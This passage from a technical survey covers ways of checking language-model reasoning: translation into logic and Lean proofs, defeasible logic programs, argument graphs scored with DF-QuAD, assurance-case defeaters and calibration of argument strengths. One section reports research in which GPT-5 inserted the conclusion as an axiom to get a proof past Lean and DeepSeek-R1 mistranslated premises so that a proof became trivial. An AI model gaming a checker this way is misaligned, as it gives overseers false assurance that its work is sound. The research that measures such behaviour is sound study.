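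A pass means a language model found no mistake in a step, given the premises it had. If the model misses a premise, it may reject a good step or fail to trace an earlier error to the steps that depend on it. GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the premises, depending on the dataset. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses a similar prompt with GPT-5 to build a tree of premises.

Maths problems suit this method because they normally state all the facts a solution needs. The clinic's answer doesn't mention the fee, so no link can lead to the fee.

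### Translating the argument into logic

A solver can replace the model's judgement of each step with a proof if the step is first translated into logic. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for the translation. For each step, a solver tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict it or entail it. If they do neither, the model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and the solver tests whether these are consistent with the earlier statements and make the step follow.

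In one example, the question is whether Charlie, a child born in 2005 who lives with his parent, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" doesn't follow from his year of birth until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Under the rule in the source document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so Charlie does too.

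A pass proves that the translated steps follow from a consistent set of translated premises. The clinic's forecast could pass just because the model added the assumption that the trial's result carries over, as could happen with the connecting premises that GAAR adds. Feng and colleagues therefore use a language model to check the premises. It rated 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to a source as supported by that source, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable.

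They describe a pass as a strong predictor of a correct answer. Their results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet support this much better for simple rule puzzles than for law or medicine. The last column below is calculated from the overall accuracy they report.

| Questions | Answers that passed | Correct among those that passed | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with stated facts and rules | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
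| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

On the biomedical questions, answers that failed the check were almost as likely to be correct as those that passed. A failure there may mean only that the model could not translate a step or find a suitable premise.

Translation errors can also change the verdict. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. A reader sees the same relation, but the solver treats them as unrelated, so a valid argument can fail. The paper also lists invented premises and a missing "for all" among the mistakes that can produce a wrong verdict.

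Mistakes that help an argument pass are more dangerous. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate and prove in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Lean guarantees that a proof follows from its axioms, but it doesn't check whether the axioms match the English premises. A model could mistranslate a premise, leave one out, invent one, or introduce a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows.

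When a model wrote the translation and proof together, Kim and colleagues found no evidence that it systematically distorted the premises to get a proof. It usually reported failure or uncertainty instead. They then separated the two tasks, fixing the translation before asking for a proof, and ran each problem three times. In 107 of the 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage. In 59 of the 105 cases they classified, it had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. An ordinary comparison of the fixed translation with the version used in the proof exposes the added axioms.

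DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the translation later, but its errors were harder to detect because the translation already contained them. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning a particular event. GPT-5 kept the two distinct, could not prove the conclusion without adding it as an axiom, and reported that the answer was uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made the proof trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and comparing earlier and later versions of the translation would not have revealed the error, because nothing had changed between them.

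A second language model may not catch such a mistake either. When DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, the model reviewing the translation missed the error. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a more specific review, in which the judge quotes the source sentence for each formula and then checks for reversed implications, misplaced negations, wrong quantifiers and swapped roles. The paper treats missing content as a separate question, since a list of correct formulas can still omit a premise.

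Translation may also hide the errors a checker is meant to find. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a faithful translation of a bad step has to preserve the mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) tested this with students' proofs. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and Lean would not accept the statement. The system revised the statement until Lean accepted it, which corrected the error, even though it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

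The same could happen to the clinic's answer. If the model had written that missed appointments fell "by 30 percentage points, from 20% to 14%", a translator might change this to six points without reporting the change, and the solver would then accept an argument that the model never made.

### Comparing the model's conclusion with a logic program's

Ordinary logic is a poor fit for the clinic's forecast because new facts can defeat the forecast without showing that any premise is false. *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* (Galitsky, 2025) instead uses a defeasible logic program, which, like ASPIC+, has both strict rules and rules that allow exceptions. In its system, ValidArgLLM, a language model writes the rules from a medical text and turns the patient's details into facts. A reasoning engine then works out which conclusions survive the counterarguments, and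 the system compares those conclusions with the language model's own diagnosis.

In his example, the rules link gout to high uric acid and uneven joint inflammation, and immune arthritis to fever and symmetrical joint inflammation. Another rule gives immune arthritis priority if the patient has a fever. If the language model answers "gout" but the program outputs "immune arthritis", the system flags the answer as a possible hallucination. If the translation leaves out the fever, the priority rule doesn't apply, and the program may reach the same wrong diagnosis as the model.

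Agreement therefore shows that the conclusion survived the objections in the program. This is weak evidence that the conclusion is correct, because the same language model wrote both the answer and the rules and may have made the same mistake in both. Disagreement shows that there is a mistake in the answer or the translation.

Galitsky also uses sentence structure to decide how firm a rule is. Main points become strict rules or facts, and supporting remarks become rules with exceptions. But sentence structure is a questionable guide to certainty. In "reminders will work because they worked in the trial", the main point is the forecast and the supporting remark is the evidence. Applied literally, the method would treat the forecast as a strict fact, even though that is the claim to be checked.

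He tested the system on three sets of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. In half of each set, he had added randomly chosen details that were incompatible with the answer. The scores are F1 for detecting the altered answers.

| Source of the questions | GPT-5 alone | With ValidArgLLM | With sentence structure as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Medicine | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
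| Everyday inferences | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

A program that flagged every answer would score 0.67 on each set, because half the answers are altered, so these gains are less impressive than they look. GPT-5 alone scored below 0.67, and ValidArgLLM scored no higher than that on everyday inferences. The other two results are more encouraging, though random incompatible details are probably easier to detect than a plausible but faulty inference. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models detected errors inserted into correct maths solutions more easily than errors a model had made itself.

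In a logic program, as in Dung's framework, an objection that nobody entered has no effect. In *Argument analysis using Answer Set Programming and Semantics-guided Large Language Models*, Rajasekharan, Zeng and Gupta (2023) represent an objection as an exception to a rule, and the rule applies unless the program can prove the exception.

They do try to find exceptions, by prompting a language model for a reason why each sub-claim might fail and then for a reply. Their only worked example is the claim that Russia was responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. The generated objection is that a rogue faction might have acted without authorisation, and the generated reply is that intercepted calls "could provide evidence" that senior officials were involved. Because that reply describes evidence that might exist, a program should not treat the objection as defeated until someone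 finds the evidence.

### Finding what a summary leaves out

An omission is easier to detect when a fuller source is available for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compared European Parliament debates with summaries written by two language models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They built one argument graph from the transcript and another from each summary, with the provisions under debate as the main claims. They used DF-QuAD to compute each provision's strength in each graph. If a summary leaves out the objections to a provision, the provision is stronger in the summary's graph than in the transcript's.

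One provision called on the European Commission and member states to continue a programme of better regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. The graph of Haiku's summary had three arguments for the provision and one against, while Sonnet's had five for and six against. A reader of Haiku's summary would think that Parliament broadly agreed, even if every sentence in it were accurate.

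The pattern was widespread in the two reported debates. The table shows the share of provisions whose strength stayed on the same side of 0.5 as in the debate, and the share whose strength stayed within 0.1 of its original value.

| Debate | Summary | Same side of 0.5 | Within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sonnet | 26% | 52% |
| First | Haiku | 19% | 30% |
| Second | Sonnet | 53% | 40% |
| Second | Haiku | 47% | 0% |

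A standard measure of similarity in meaning scored all four summaries between 0.82 and 0.84 out of 1, so it barely distinguished them. The argument graphs show much more, but their figures are rough. Several provisions had a strength of almost exactly 0.5 in the debate, and a tiny change could move them to the other side of 0.5, so the last column is more informative.

Some of the differences may also come from how the researchers built the graphs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which they used to identify the links, had matched the human labels for only 68% of pairs in their test. In the transcripts, a speech argument could attack or support only earlier ones, but the summaries had no such restriction. Some links also look doubtful, such as one in the graph of Haiku's summary that treats a sentence about investing in education and research as support for the provision on better regulation.

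The same comparison could help the clinic's manager if the trial report mentions the fee and the model's answer doesn't. Suppose the forecast has a base score of 0.5, the trial supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the fee attacks it with the same strength. The forecast stays at 0.5 in the report's graph but rises to 0.9 in the answer's graph, and the difference would alert her to look for the missing objection. If the report doesn't mention the fee either, both graphs give 0.9.

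### Recording objections in safety engineering

Safety engineers face the same problem when they argue that a train or an aircraft is safe enough to use. They set out the argument in an assurance case, which links claims about the system to evidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing such cases, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), requires engineers to search for reasons the argument might fail, called defeaters, and to record them in the finished case.

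*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that an Assurance 2.0 case also contains side claims, which state the assumptions a step needs. Engineers try to make the steps deductive, so that the sub-claims and side claims together guarantee the main claim. A defeater can challenge a claim, a piece of evidence or the argument connecting them, so the method covers both rebutting and undercutting attacks.

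Engineers then have to deal with each defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks that includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. According to the paper, the engineers must defeat an objection to the evidence for this claim, mitigate it, or accept it as a residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and they can't remove or reduce it, the case fails.

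A record for the clinic might look like this:

| Defeater | What it challenges | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreported the percentages | The evidence | The manager finds both figures in the trial report | Defeated |
| The trial excluded patients without phones | The step from the trial to this clinic | Registration forms list current mobile numbers for nearly all patients | Defeated, assuming the forms are up to date |
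| Patients may start to ignore the messages | The forecast | The clinic will review attendance every three months and change the messages if needed | Mitigated |
| The true cut may be nearer 20% than 30% | The size of the forecast | Reminders are cheap enough to be worthwhile at 20% | Accepted as a residual doubt |
| The other clinic introduced a fee in the same month | The step from the fall to its cause | No data separate the two effects | Unresolved, so the case fails |

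A later reader can see from the record that the answer about phones depends on the registration forms, and can reopen the question if the forms turn out to be old. A list of supported sub-claims would not show that dependence. For this reason, *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumptions and potential impact. It describes the rationale as especially important when someone dismisses a defeater, because it lets reviewers check whether the dismissal was justified.

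But the fee can appear in the table only if someone thinks of it. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that engineers often lack a systematic way to find defeaters, and that the results depend on the reviewers' expertise and their tendency to look for confirmation. Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter that tendency by having people develop counterclaims and build cases for them. At the clinic, someone would have to argue that reminders made no difference in the trial and explain why missed appointments fell anyway, which would give them a reason to ask what else the other clinic changed that month.

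## Do verdicts improve when arguments for and against are weighed formally?

An objection counts in an argumentation framework only if someone enters it. Freedman and colleagues introduced argumentative language models (ArgLLMs) in 2024, which address this by prompting the model for an objection to every claim. In their tests, the best variants were about as accurate as the same models without a graph. Later systems train the scores, combine several models or bring in outside evidence. Some do better, but it is often hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the formal rule.

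### One argument for and one against

An ArgLLM writes and scores its own arguments, uses DF-QuAD to combine the scores into a final strength for the claim, and labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5. The model writes a short supporting argument and a short attacking one in response to separate prompts, and can decline if it has no convincing argument. It then gives each argument a single score, which must cover both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or refutes the claim.

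A deeper version adds a supporter and an attacker for each argument, making six arguments in all. The claim's base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence that the claim is true.

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covers common misconceptions, one requires several steps of reasoning, and one comes from medical board exams. For comparison, they asked each model for a direct answer, a confidence score alone (above 50% counted as true), and an answer after step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). They also ran the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the first three columns averaged over the seven models.

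| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medical | Medical, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72 | 66 | 60 | 85 |
| Confidence score alone | 72 | 65 | 59 | 82 |
| Chain of thought | 74 | 68 | 62 | 85 |
| Two arguments, neutral base score | 67 | 60 | 55 | 74 |
| Six arguments, neutral base score | 67 | 61 | 56 | 76 |
| Two arguments, model's own base score | 74 | 66 | 58 | 83 |
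| Six arguments, model's own base score | 73 | 65 | 58 | 80 |

When the model supplied the base score, the argumentative method performed about as well as direct questions and about two points worse than chain of thought. Each model's result on 500 claims has a margin of error of about four points, so small differences for a single model mean little. GPT-4o did best without any arguments.

### How much the arguments contribute

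With a neutral base score and one argument on each side, the verdict depends only on which argument the model scored higher, and a tie counts as "false". Averaged over the seven models and three sets of claims, these verdicts were right 60% of the time. Using the model's own confidence as the base score raised this to 66%, but the confidence score alone, with no arguments, was also right 66% of the time.

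The arguments added almost nothing beyond the model's own confidence score for the claim. Across 22 combinations of model and dataset, including those with GPT-4o, adding two arguments to that score raised accuracy in 10, lowered it in six and made no difference in six.

The arithmetic of DF-QuAD helps explain this. A claim that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.5 only if the attacking argument's score is 0.375 higher than the supporting argument's, so when the model is confident about a claim, two arguments with similar scores cannot change the verdict. Even when the arguments can change it, the same model wrote and scored both, and they may reflect the same mistaken belief.

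The choice of prompt also matters. On a separate set of claims, Freedman and colleagues tested nine combinations of prompts for writing and scoring arguments. Compared with the confidence score alone, adding arguments changed average accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.5 points. For their main experiments, they chose the combination with the largest gain, but most of that gain disappeared there.

These experiments reveal little about DF-QuAD itself. The researchers repeated them with another semantics, the quadratic energy model, which subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' and turns the result into a shift from the base score. With a neutral base score and two arguments, all seven models had exactly the same accuracy under both rules, because both favour whichever side has the higher score. The formula can make a real difference only when there are more arguments to combine.

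### Training the scores through the formula

Freedman and colleagues took GPT-4o's results as a sign that even powerful models are not very good at writing and rating arguments without being trained for it. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do both. Their method also adds a third verdict, "uncertain". Every claim starts with a strength of 0.5. It counts as true if its final strength is at least two thirds, false if it is at most one third, and uncertain in between. The model can write any number of arguments, but each must support or attack the claim directly.

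The third verdict, "uncertain", suits the clinic's forecast. Suppose the trial supports the forecast with a score of 0.8, and the other clinic's fee has a score of 0.9. In a graph with only one level, the fee has to attack the forecast directly, and the forecast ends at 0.45. But the fee is an undercutter, so it should attack the argument from the trial instead. That argument then falls to 0.08, and the forecast ends at 0.54. With three verdicts, the forecast is uncertain in both graphs, whereas a single threshold of 0.5 would make it "false" in the first and "true" in the second, although the fee gives no reason to think that reminders fail.

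To train the scorer, the researchers needed only claims labelled true, false or uncertain, not ratings of individual arguments. The scorer first learns to reproduce the scores that the untrained model gives when prompted. DF-QuAD then combines the scorer's argument scores into a strength for each claim, and training reduces the squared difference between that strength and a target of 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain or 0 for false. If a false claim has a supporting argument scored 0.8 and an attacking argument scored 0.6, its strength is 0.6. Its target is 0, so training lowers the supporting argument's score and raises the attacking argument's.

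Some versions of the scorer were also meant to give similar scores to arguments that differ only in wording, and to rank arguments by quality. The ranking goal used sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in order from best to worst.

A separate stage trained the model that writes the arguments. For each claim, the model wrote two sets of arguments and received a higher reward the closer the claim's strength came to the range for the correct verdict. An invented argument that leads to the right verdict gets the same reward as a sound one, so this training could improve the verdicts without improving the evidence for them.

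The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 claims. They tested it on a mixed set of 750 claims, a third of them uncertain, and on 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. In AVeriTeC, "uncertain" meant that the evidence conflicted. The researchers left out claims that merely lacked evidence. The table gives accuracy on the mixed set and balanced accuracy on AVeriTeC, both in per cent. Guessing would score about 33% on either. The last column shows how closely each scorer's ranking of arguments matched the expected order, where 1 is a perfect match.

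| Method | Mixed set | AVeriTeC | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 63.5 | 45.4 | |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 65.9 | 44.6 | |
| Direct answer, trained by reward | 59.2 | 48.5 | |
| Untrained arguments, every score 0.5 | 55.5 | 40.5 | |
| Untrained arguments and scores | 58.5 | 40.6 | 0.88 |
| Trained arguments, untrained scores | 59.1 | 42.6 | |
| Scorer trained on Qwen's arguments | 58.8 | 41.5 | 0.53 |
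| The same, with ranking and consistency goals | 59.0 | 47.1 | 0.94 |
| Scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments | 67.7 | 46.0 | 0.71 |
| The same, with ranking and consistency goals | 58.4 | 46.6 | 0.92 |

Without training, the argumentative method did clearly worse than a direct answer on both sets. When every argument scored 0.5, the verdict depended only on how many arguments the model had written on each side, and this gave 55.5% on the mixed set. Using the model's own scores instead added just three points.

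Training through DF-QuAD made a large difference to one scorer, the one that learned from GPT-5's arguments. It reached 58.8% on the mixed set after the imitation stage and 67.7% after the full training, the best result on that set. The fairest comparison is with the direct model trained on labelled examples, which scored 65.9%, because both learned from labelled claims. The difference of 1.8 points is well within the margin of error.

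Part of the gain also seems to come from GPT-5's arguments. The scorer that learned the same way from Qwen's arguments reached only 58.8%, even though it had arguments for twice as many claims. The direct models did not learn from anything GPT-5 wrote, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the formal rule from the benefit of a stronger model's arguments.

Another weakness of the mixed set is that its true and false claims come from one dataset and its uncertain claims from a collection of debate topics. The training claims are split similarly, so a system could do well partly by recognising which claims look like debate topics, without judging how strong the arguments are. In AVeriTeC, all three kinds of claim come from the same source, and a direct model stayed ahead with 48.5%, compared with at most 47.1% for the argumentative methods. Moving the thresholds to 0.4 and 0.6 raised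 one argumentative system to 48.5%, but it then scored only 53.8% on the mixed set.

Training the argument writer helped less. With untrained scores, it added about half a point on the mixed set and two points on AVeriTeC. Combining the trained writer with the best scorer gave 66.8% on the mixed set, slightly less than that scorer achieved with arguments from the untrained writer. Freedman and colleagues suggest this may be because the scorer had learned from arguments unlike those the trained writer produced.

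They also repeated the scorer experiments with a second model, Gemma-4-E4B. Training again improved on untrained argumentation, but its best results, 51.7% on the mixed set and 40.4% on AVeriTeC, were lower than the 52.4% and 44.4% from asking Gemma directly without any training.

The two scorers that ranked arguments best gave the best verdicts of the argumentative methods on AVeriTeC, but not on the mixed set. There, their verdict accuracy was only 59.0% and 58.4%, and the most accurate scorer ranked arguments less well than the untrained model did. A scorer trained only on verdicts can learn to assign scores that produce correct verdicts but don't reflect the quality of the arguments.

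However, the conflict between ranking and accuracy may partly come from DF-QuAD. When the researchers retrained the scorers with the quadratic energy model instead, the accuracy of the GPT-5 scorer with the ranking and consistency goals rose from 58.4% to 68.0% on the mixed set. The accuracy of the other three scorers changed by about two points or less.

The two formulas can disagree when there are several arguments. Suppose a claim has three supporters and two attackers, all with a strength of 0.8. DF-QuAD combines the supporters into 0.992 and the attackers into 0.96, so the claim ends at 0.516 and is uncertain. The quadratic energy model adds the strengths up to 2.4 and 1.6, so the claim ends at about 0.70 and counts as true. DF-QuAD gives little weight to a third strong argument because the first two have already brought the total close to 1. Whether that is right depends on whether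 the third argument adds anything new, which neither formula measures.

### Merging arguments from several models

A single model may miss an important objection, so *MArgE* collects arguments from three small open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Each model generates up to three arguments about the claim and labels each of its own arguments as supporting or attacking it. A deeper version adds up to three arguments about each of those arguments. The system merges all the arguments into one graph, and GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, scores them.

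The tests used the same three kinds of claim as the ArgLLM experiments. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the versions without the deeper arguments.

| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models vote after chain of thought | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Three separate graphs vote, neutral base score | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
| One merged graph, neutral base score | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
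| GPT-4o mini alone, after chain of thought | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Three separate graphs vote, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| One merged graph, GPT-4o mini rates the claim | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments gave by far the biggest improvement, about 13 points on average. The ArgLLM experiments showed the same pattern, but it is stronger here because the model rating the claim has more knowledge than the models writing the arguments. When the claim had a neutral base score, the verdicts were still much worse than GPT-4o mini's own answers, even though it scored every argument.

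The deeper version with a rated claim did best overall, scoring 83.7%, 80.4% and 73.3% on the three sets. It averaged 79.1%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4o mini alone. The merged graph did better on misconceptions and worse on medical claims, perhaps because the small models' medical arguments were poor.

The best evidence that the formal structure itself helps comes from comparing merged and separate graphs. Both systems used arguments written by the same small models and scored by GPT-4o mini. The merged system combined all the arguments in a single calculation, while the other took a majority vote of three verdicts. The merged graph did better in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. It keeps information about how close each verdict was, which a majority vote discards. The advantage may be slightly overstated, because *MArgE* has two ways of merging the graphs and the table shows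 whichever did better on the test claims.

The researchers also compared the merged graph with a debate, in which two of the small models argued for three rounds and GPT-4o mini decided the winner. Debate results depended heavily on which model took which side. With Llama and Phi, accuracy on misconceptions ranged from 59.4% to 84.2%, while the merged graph from the same two models reached about 82% without assigning sides. The best debate arrangement beat the merged graph in only two of nine comparisons, and a user would have to know in advance which arrangement that was.

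This result may not be due to the formula, because the two methods also gave GPT-4o mini different material and different amounts of work. In the debates between Llama and Mistral, GPT-4o mini read about 500 tokens (word fragments) per claim. It read about 4,000 for the simpler merged graph and 13,000 for the deeper one, mainly because it scored each argument with a separate prompt. The small models, however, read and wrote less for the simpler graph than for a debate. None of the comparisons gave GPT-4o mini the full list of arguments from the merged graph and asked it for a verdict. That test would show more directly whether DF-QuAD weighs arguments better than a language model does.

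### Bringing in outside evidence

ArgLLMs, inference-time argumentation and *MArgE* all rely on what the models learned in training. Their arguments would include the other clinic's fee only if a model had learned about it in training or guessed it. Other systems take their arguments from documents, which could contain such an objection.

ArgRAG (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) searches for evidence and weighs it in a QBAF. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as a system that needs no training. It represents in a graph how the retrieved evidence and the claim support or attack each other, then computes their strengths. For the clinic, a search might return both the trial report and a notice about the fee, and both would enter the graph.

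If such a system beats an ArgLLM, the retrieved documents alone may explain the improvement. To isolate the effect of the graph, a researcher would have to give the same passages to a model that answers directly. Retrieval also makes duplicate arguments more likely, since several web pages may repeat one press release.

Retrieval is useful for forecasting because the relevant events often happened after a model's training ended. Forecasting also tests accuracy more cleanly than the three sets of claims above, which were based on questions that had been public for years. A model's training data may include some of those answers, but it cannot include the outcome of an event that has not happened. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of ArgLLMs, cites a forecasting system by Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026) that combines retrieved evidence, argumentation and several language-model agents.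 Comparing such a system with a single model would test all three additions at once. Isolating the effect of the formal rule would require keeping the agents and documents the same and changing only the method of combining them.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) also takes arguments from people, using the transcript of a debate as evidence. An agent for each selected speaker reads that speaker's remarks in order and writes an argument for or against the claim. In a deeper version, every agent then adds one supporting and one attacking argument and chooses which existing argument each should target. A speaker's objection to someone else's evidence can therefore attack that evidence instead of the main claim. The system uses the same semantics as ArgLLMs.

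*PeerArg* (Sukpanichnant, Rapberger and Toni, 2024) came closer to a fair comparison by giving both systems the same evidence, the reviews of a scientific paper. Each system had to predict whether a conference or journal had accepted the paper. In the argumentative system, a language model links each sentence of a review to one or more of seven qualities, such as clarity and novelty. Positive sentences support the qualities they are linked to, and negative sentences attack them. A quality then supports acceptance if its strength is above the midpoint of 0.5 and attacks acceptance if it is below. The strength of that support or attack is twice the distance from the midpoint, so a quality at 0.8 supports acceptance with a strength of 0.6, and a quality at 0.3 attacks it with a strength of 0.4.

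The comparison system, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, predicted the decision directly from the reviews and four worked examples. The argumentative system did better on all three datasets with one particular combination of settings. This is some evidence that structure can help when both systems read the same reviews. But a system with many possible settings has many chances to beat a fixed competitor, so the result would be more convincing if the researchers had chosen the settings beforehand. The argumentative system also had a list of the qualities that reviewers are supposed to judge, which may have helped as much as the formula did.

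### Checking a report against known facts

Cakar and Kristensson used argument graphs to check whole documents. In their system, several agents play experts on different subjects and write a risk assessment together. A trained model extracts its statements, and a classifier decides whether each statement supports another, attacks it or does neither. The user can add a list of facts, which the system compares with the statements in the same way.

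To demonstrate this, the researchers picked statements from a finished risk assessment and wrote facts that contradicted them. The system identified planted facts that attacked the assessment. The researchers did not report how many contradictions it missed or how many sound statements it flagged, and they did not measure whether the assessments became more accurate.

They tested the components separately, which is the closest they came to measuring this. The GPT-4.1 model trained to extract statements matched the annotators' exact boundaries in student essays with an F1 of 0.87, far above the 0.33 that Pirozelli and colleagues' system reached on student essays using prompts alone, although the two tests may not be fully comparable. The classifier was less reliable at detecting attacks. On short texts in which people had already marked the statements, it found 70% of the attacks, and 89%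 of the attacks it reported were real. A system with the same error rates would miss about three in ten contradictions between the facts and a report.

If this system does catch errors, it is mainly because of the list of facts and the classifier. Finding a statement that contradicts a fact only requires comparing the two, which can be done without a semantics. A semantics helps determine which other conclusions to give up along with the contradicted statement. That was difficult here because the risk assessment had about 12 supporting links for every attack, and a single attack could spread a long way through the chains of support. Cakar and Kristensson note that limiting how far the program follows these chains makes the calculation more manageable. But a conclusion that depends on the contradicted statement through a longer chain could then remain accepted.

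## What do the numbers attached to arguments mean?

Freedman and colleagues' system judged the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works to be "True (75% confidence)". *ArgLLM-App* also labels strengths as confidence. DF-QuAD combines base scores by a fixed formula and never compares the result with how often such claims are true. A score of 75% therefore doesn't imply that about three in four claims with that score are true, though a reader would reasonably assume so.

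Researchers can test whether the two agree, a property called calibration. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, treated each claim's final strength as a probability and computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and giving every claim a probability of 0.5 produces a score of 0.25.

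Three small models were tested on the same three sets of 500 claims, with one or two layers of arguments and either a neutral base score for the claim or the model's own, making 36 settings. GPT-4o mini's strengths had Brier scores between 0.135 and 0.225, where lower is better. But in 11 of the 36 settings the score was above 0.25, which is worse than forecasting 0.5 for every claim. On claims that need several steps of reasoning, using Llama 3.1's own base scores instead of neutral ones left accuracy at about 60% but worsened the Brier score from 0.239 to 0.324. The strengths had probably moved closer to 0 and 1 without becoming more accurate.

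### Facts, inferences and missing arguments

A single base score can hide which part of an argument is in doubt. If a model gives the clinic's trial argument 0.5, the score could reflect doubt that missed appointments really fell from 20% to 14%, or confidence in those figures but doubt that they apply outside the trial. Looking up the trial report would settle only the doubt about the figures.

A graph can separate doubt about the figures from doubt about the inference by representing the latter as an undercutter. Suppose the trial argument starts at 0.95 because the figures are almost certain, and an undercutter about the difference between the clinics has a strength of 0.45. The trial argument then falls to about 0.52, and the manager can see which number to dispute.

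The graph has no node for uncertainty about whether it is complete. An unopposed forecast gets the same strength whether the manager has spent a month looking for objections or hasn't looked. Similarly, a neutral claim stays at 0.5 whether strong arguments on both sides cancel out or it has no arguments. Readers therefore need to know what objections someone looked for, as well as the final strength.

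### Counting the same evidence twice

In DF-QuAD, as calculated earlier, a neutral claim with a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70 ends at 0.575. Suppose a model then adds a paraphrase of the supporter, also scored 0.85:

1. The combined support is 1 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.9775.
2. This exceeds the attack by 0.9775 − 0.70 = 0.2775.
3. The claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2775 ≈ 0.64.

The claim is stronger although nobody has added any evidence. DF-QuAD combines supporters using the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. If two independent trials each had an 85% chance of being sound, there would be a 97.75% chance that at least one was. But an argument and its paraphrase are sound or unsound together, so the chance remains 85%. DF-QuAD gives 0.64 whether the second supporter is an independent trial or a paraphrase.

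Merging the duplicates restores the 0.575, but someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate, and similar wording is a poor guide. "Missed appointments fell from 20% to 14% in a Leeds trial" differs by one word from the same sentence about Bristol, but the two sentences report different trials, so merging them would discard evidence. Conversely, two news articles may share almost no wording and still rely on the same press release.

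Another repair is to model the dependence between arguments. If two supporters overlap by half, a simple rule could put their combined strength halfway between 0.85 and 0.9775, which would give the claim about 0.61. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 semantics by Amgoud and colleagues that accounts for similarity between arguments. Someone has to estimate the overlap between each pair of arguments, and ten arguments have 45 pairs.

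If the press release were drawn as a separate argument supporting both articles, an objection to it would weaken both. Freedman and colleagues' trees don't allow this because each argument has only one path to the root. Even in a graph that allowed it, DF-QuAD would combine the two articles as if they were independent.

Collecting arguments from several models, as *MArgE* does, doesn't ensure that the arguments are independent either. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about a collection of synthetic financial documents. The models tended to get the same questions wrong, with an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs. The automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, and a provisional rescoring lowered the correlation to 0.21. A second model that offers the same argument may therefore be repeating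 the same mistake.

### Where base scores come from

The simplest way to get a base score is to ask the model for a percentage. Researchers can also ask the model whether a statement is true and read off the probability it assigns to "true" as its next word, although many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. A third method is to run the same prompt several times and measure how well the outputs agree.

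Zhou and colleagues compared asking the model for a percentage with three methods that generate ten samples. One of these methods, semantic entropy, groups samples that have the same meaning, estimates each group's probability p from the model's word probabilities, and adds up −p × log p across the groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten samples mean the same thing and about 0.69 if they form two equally likely groups. Lower entropy produces a higher base score.

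The other two methods use an NLI model to compare the samples. LUQ (Long-text Uncertainty Quantification) averages how strongly the samples entail rather than contradict one another. Eccentricity represents the samples as points, with similar ones close together, and measures how far the points lie from the centre.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on claims about common misconceptions, with one argument on each side.

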